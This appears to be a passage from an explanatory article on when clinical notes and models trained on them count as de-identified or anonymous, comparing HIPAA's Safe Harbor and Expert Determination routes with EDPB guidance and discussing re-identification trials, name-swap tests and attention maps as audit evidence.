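Under the Safe Harbor route, the hospital must remove the 18 kinds of identifier on the HHS checklist, including from free text, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. If Harbour Clinic knows that the town has only one retired lighthouse keeper, it should delete the occupation as well as the name and the date. Down-weighting a name leaves it in the note, so it can't meet the Safe Harbor requirements.

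HHS does not treat knowledge of re-identification research as actual knowledge about a hospital's own data. A hospital could read about the New York experiment and still use Safe Harbor. But if it ran the attack on its own redacted notes and identified patients, those notes would again count as protected information. The rule may therefore discourage hospitals from running the most informative test of their own risk.

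The Expert Determination route fits the tests better. A qualified expert must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even with other information reasonably available to that recipient, and must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk, and some experts put an expiry date on their conclusions because technology and outside data change.

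HHS suggests judging a detail's identification risk by whether it stays the same over time, whether outside sources link it to a name, and how few people share it. A troponin result is low risk on the first two criteria, while a date of birth is high risk on all three. Making details less precise can greatly reduce the risk. The combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a zip code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, compared with over 50% for full date of birth, sex and five-digit zip code.

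An expert could use a re-identification trial directly in this assessment. The swap test would add little, because a diagnosis can depend on a name without revealing it.

The two routes were still in place in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described them. In November, HHS issued a final rule changing the Privacy Rule. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reports that the rule's stated aims are to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their information. Those aims don't suggest a new de-identification standard, but a clinic should check the final text before relying on older guidance.

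### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

HHS developed its guidance with a 2010 workshop on data sets, long before hospitals could train large language models on their notes. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of EU countries, explicitly considered when a trained model falls outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

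The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions take into account all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

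Filtering names out of a model's answers can help protect against people who query the model, but not against someone who has the model itself. Regulators may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a hospital's staff can use. A model designed to supply personal data from its training set can't count as anonymous.

The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, and the mathematics of ε suggests similar caution. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the training measures that regulators should look for, but no single measure is conclusive.

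In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that update the general European test for anonymous data. The consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can safely count as anonymous if they meet three criteria:

- No record has a unique combination of details.
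- Nobody can link a record to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can infer something meaningful about a particular person that depends on that person's data.

Failing one of these criteria calls for further analysis but doesn't automatically make the data personal. A model can fail the inference criterion if prompting it with some details about a patient reveals others. The draft suggests checking whether an inference depends on the patient's own data by comparing the results with and without that patient's records. Differential privacy limits how much those results can differ.

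The draft also says that an attack can succeed by identifying a single person in a large data set, so a low average success rate is not enough to rule out identification. But an attack succeeds only if the attacker has good reason to trust the answer. In the EDPB's example, an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary doesn't count as identification, because the attacker can't tell whose salary it is.

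By that standard, the 9% in the New York experiment needs closer examination, because the system sometimes gave a wrong patient a probability of 0.95 or more. Its confidence did not reliably show which matches were right. A re-identification trial should report how often the most confident matches are correct, as well as the overall rate.

A passing result may not stay valid. The EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and recommends repeating the assessment periodically. It also warns organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. HHS does not expect a hospital to presume that every recipient has a researcher's skills, whereas the EDPB wants the assessment to reflect current attack techniques, so a note could satisfy Safe Harbor and still be personal data in Europe.

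### What an attention map could add to the file

When an owner claims a model is anonymous, the EDPB suggests documenting the privacy risk assessments, the assumed attackers, the protective measures, and the results of each test, including who ran it, when and how. The EDPB doesn't mention attention maps, though its list allows other evidence.

Notes with unusually high attention weights on the patient's name are sensible places for an auditor to start swapping names. The auditor should report those notes separately from the random sample, because including cases chosen as suspicious would distort the estimate of how often names matter.

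The vendor could also compare attention maps from successive versions of the model. If each map combines the same heads, layers and positions, a sudden rise in attention to names might be a reason to rerun the tests. A steady map wouldn't justify skipping them, because retraining can change what a model has memorised without changing the map.

The file should describe an attention map as a record of how the auditor chose the tests. Access to the map should be restricted in the same way as access to the note, because attention weights depend on the note's text. If swapping "Okafor" for another name moves the prediction six points more than the control does, that result is still valid even if the map shows almost no weight on "Okafor".
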